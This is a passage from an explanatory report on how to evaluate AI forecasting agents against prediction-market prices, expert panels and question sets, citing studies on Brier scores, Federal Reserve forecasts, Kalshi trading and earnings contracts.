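Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. The standard error of the system's lead is roughly 0.02, so the lead could easily be luck. For 1,750 markets still open, they scored the forecasts against the price instead of the result. The system scored 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without it. This test measures agreement with the market, since an agent that copied the price would score a perfect zero. A score of 0.052 means the forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage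 points.

A benchmark without a market price to compare against can make weak forecasters look impressive. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to search for evidence and forecast Polymarket questions. They tested the model, without showing it the market price, on 265 questions that the market had priced between 10% and 90%.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
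|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Trained small model | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 |
| Three other commercial models | 0.273 to 0.286 |

As the paper reports, the small model beat every leading model tested, but all of them did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. The models could make only three searches per question, and newer models would probably do better. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the market price, the scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but no model reliably beat the market.

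### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system could use only information from before each decision. According to Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, the AI system matched the market's accuracy. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment "to see where the market errs". The system had consulted market prices, so matching the market isn't evidence of independent skill.

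The superforecasters appear to have done better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Rates were cut at the September 2025 meeting. Beforehand, the superforecasters had put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s and the AI system's fell below 90% for a time.

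The Federal Reserve schedules only eight decisions a year, so a test that runs from November 2024 to mid-2026 includes about fourteen. Suppose the market price puts the most likely outcome at 92% before each meeting, and 92% is exactly right. The chance that all fourteen meetings pass without a surprise is then 31%. In that case, a forecaster who said 100% every time would beat the market by 0.0064 in Brier score with no extra knowledge, although one surprise would cancel the gains from 24 correct forecasts.

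Good Judgment's other example is harder to dismiss as overconfidence. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's rate increases. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and the Fed kept raising rates. An AI system that follows market trackers would probably have changed its forecast along with the futures. However, this is only one episode, and Good Judgment chose it.

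### Good forecasts and profitable trades

A better forecast doesn't always produce a profitable trade. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on whether US prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents. The highest bid for Yes was 28 cents, so the midpoint was 30%. After Kalshi's fee, buying Yes was profitable on average only if the true chance was above 33.5%, and buying No only if it was below 26.6%. A model that correctly estimated the chance at 33% would have been more accurate than the midpoint, but neither purchase would have been profitable on average.

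Traders can also profit without forecasting. On Kalshi, those who post offers earn more than those who accept them. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made 1.7% without forecasting the events. An agent running GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now outdated model, lost 2.8%. Random trading lost only 0.1%, largely because it traded 83 contracts, while the agent traded 2,077. Four events are too few to rank the methods, but they show that trading activity can affect returns as much as forecasting does.

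FutureSearch likewise warns that profit depends on when a trader buys and sells, how much they stake, and whether the other side knows something they don't. Bartlett's results suggest that the danger of trading against someone better informed is greatest in contracts about a single company or person, where trades by well-informed people moved prices more than in broader markets.

### Shares, options and company earnings

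Financial markets are far deeper than prediction markets, but their prices are harder to read as probabilities. A share price is what investors will pay for uncertain future profits, so it isn't the probability of any particular event. Oil futures rise when a war looks more likely, but they also respond to demand, weather and production.

Some options come closer, because traders can combine them into a contract that pays a fixed sum if, say, share prices fall by a fifth. Even then, the price includes compensation for risk. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, give the general formula for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens:

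price = probability ÷ (1 + interest) + risk adjustment

The interest covers the life of the contract. The risk adjustment is positive if the event tends to happen when investors most need money. Suppose a crash has a 10% chance, and investors value a dollar received in a crash at 1.5 times an ordinary dollar. Ignoring interest, they will pay 15 cents for the contract, as a kind of insurance. A model that forecasts 10% would then beat the price by 0.0025 in expected Brier score, though the investors may know the true chance just as well.

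Contracts on company earnings largely avoid both problems. Since September 2025, Polymarket has offered contracts that pay $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the analysts' average forecast. They usually last less than ten days. At 4% annual interest, a contract with a 60% chance of paying is worth 59.9 cents ten days before it pays. At 20% interest, it is worth 59.7 cents. One company's results also have little effect on most investors' wealth, so the risk adjustment should be small.

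The evidence that these prices are accurate is weaker than it looks. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 299 contracts, with average trading of about $23,000 each. The price on the day before the announcement was right 77% of the time, compared with 62% for the analysts' latest forecasts. But 74% of the companies beat the original forecast, so always predicting "beat" would have been right almost as often. A tester using these contracts should compare the agent with that rule as well as with the price.

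### Substitutes for a market

Many important questions have no market price. Some are too far in the future, too specialised, or private to one organisation. Others are conditional, such as how unemployment would change if a government raised a tax. Markets rarely cover these, partly because the exchange has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met.

The tester then needs another yardstick, and each of the common substitutes gives somebody a different opportunity to alter it.

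| Substitute | Who could alter it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of expert forecasters | The organiser and the panel, until someone seals the forecasts | Close to the best AI systems in 2026 |
| Set of questions with known answers | Whoever writes, selects and settles the questions | Answers are reliable, but often no rival forecast exists |
| Thin market | Anyone with a modest sum | Varies, and often nobody has checked |
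| Subsidised market | The same people, at a higher cost | Depends on whether informed traders take part |

Expert panels are probably the best substitute for market prices on important one-off questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. But a panel can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, which makes it impractical for testing hundreds of models.

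Questions with known answers are much easier to reuse. FutureSearch's set of 1,907 can measure the difference between two systems to within about 0.003 on its scoring scale. The agent can't access the results, but the company's own automated system writes and settles the questions, so an outsider has to trust that process. Alur and colleagues point out that nobody can go back and collect expert forecasts for old questions. Without forecasts recorded at the time, the tester can compare two AI systems but can't tell whether either is good.

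A sponsor can improve a thin market by funding an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. Under one standard design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, if the sponsor risks at most $1,000 on a yes-or-no question, someone would have to spend $322 to move the price from 50% to 60%. If 50% is correct, their expected loss is only about $30. With ten times the subsidy, both figures are ten times larger. A loss of that size might deter a prankster, but probably not a company that wants its model to look good.

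An organisation can run a market among its staff for private questions, such as whether a product will be ready on time. Google and Microsoft have tried this, though the *Asterisk* essay describes all such trials as small. The staff who know most about the product may also be able to delay it, and so influence the outcome they are betting on.

### Whether the skill carries over

If no substitute for market prices is good enough, a tester might judge an agent on questions that have prices and assume it is equally good at the rest. That assumption could hold only for a general forecasting system or for an agent's ability to build new models, because a finished tennis model can't forecast inflation.

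FutureSearch describes a tool that compares AI forecasts with Kalshi prices. The company argues that if an AI system can beat the crowd's probabilities, its methods are worth applying to questions without a market price. This is plausible, because looking up how often similar events happened and weighing recent news are useful whether or not a question has a market.

Alur and colleagues' results give this some support. Only 76 of their 498 ForecastBench questions came from prediction markets or similar forecasting sites, yet the system was about as accurate as superforecasters on the whole set. But most of the other questions were about published statistics, which makes them easier to research than private or unprecedented questions. Good Judgment says its clients typically ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data.

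A tool's success against a market price may also depend on prices from other markets. One of the research agents in FutureSearch's tool looks up prices on other prediction markets, so the tool could beat Kalshi partly by consulting Polymarket. It would lose that help on a question that no market has priced. In Afifi and colleagues' experiment, hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of the large commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075, but those of the small model by only about 0.04. The system that forecasts best with prices may therefore not be the best choice for questions without them.

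Forecasting systems that perform equally well on short-term questions can differ on longer-term ones. FutureSearch ran the same language model in two different programs. The programs tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.144.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question means. Newer systems are probably better, but the experts Alexander consulted still expected them to do worse than the best human forecasters.

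Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Alexander says human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts attribute this to chance or unusual questions. Nobody could have predicted these errors from a good record on elections and interest rates.

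An agent's lead over market prices is useful evidence of how well it will forecast similar questions, such as next month's unemployment after a good record on inflation, but weak evidence for questions that differ in several ways at once. A tester can partly measure how much the lead shrinks by developing the agent on one subject and testing it on another, with the prices hidden from the agent but available for scoring. If a lead on economics disappears in politics, there is little reason to expect it to hold on questions that differ even more from economics.

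Conditional questions, which ask what would happen if a decision were different, need a different test because we can observe only one course of events in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position. They can change one decision, run the game many times and compare the results with an AI system's forecasts. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment can show how much less accurate a system is on conditional questions than on questions about what will happen.
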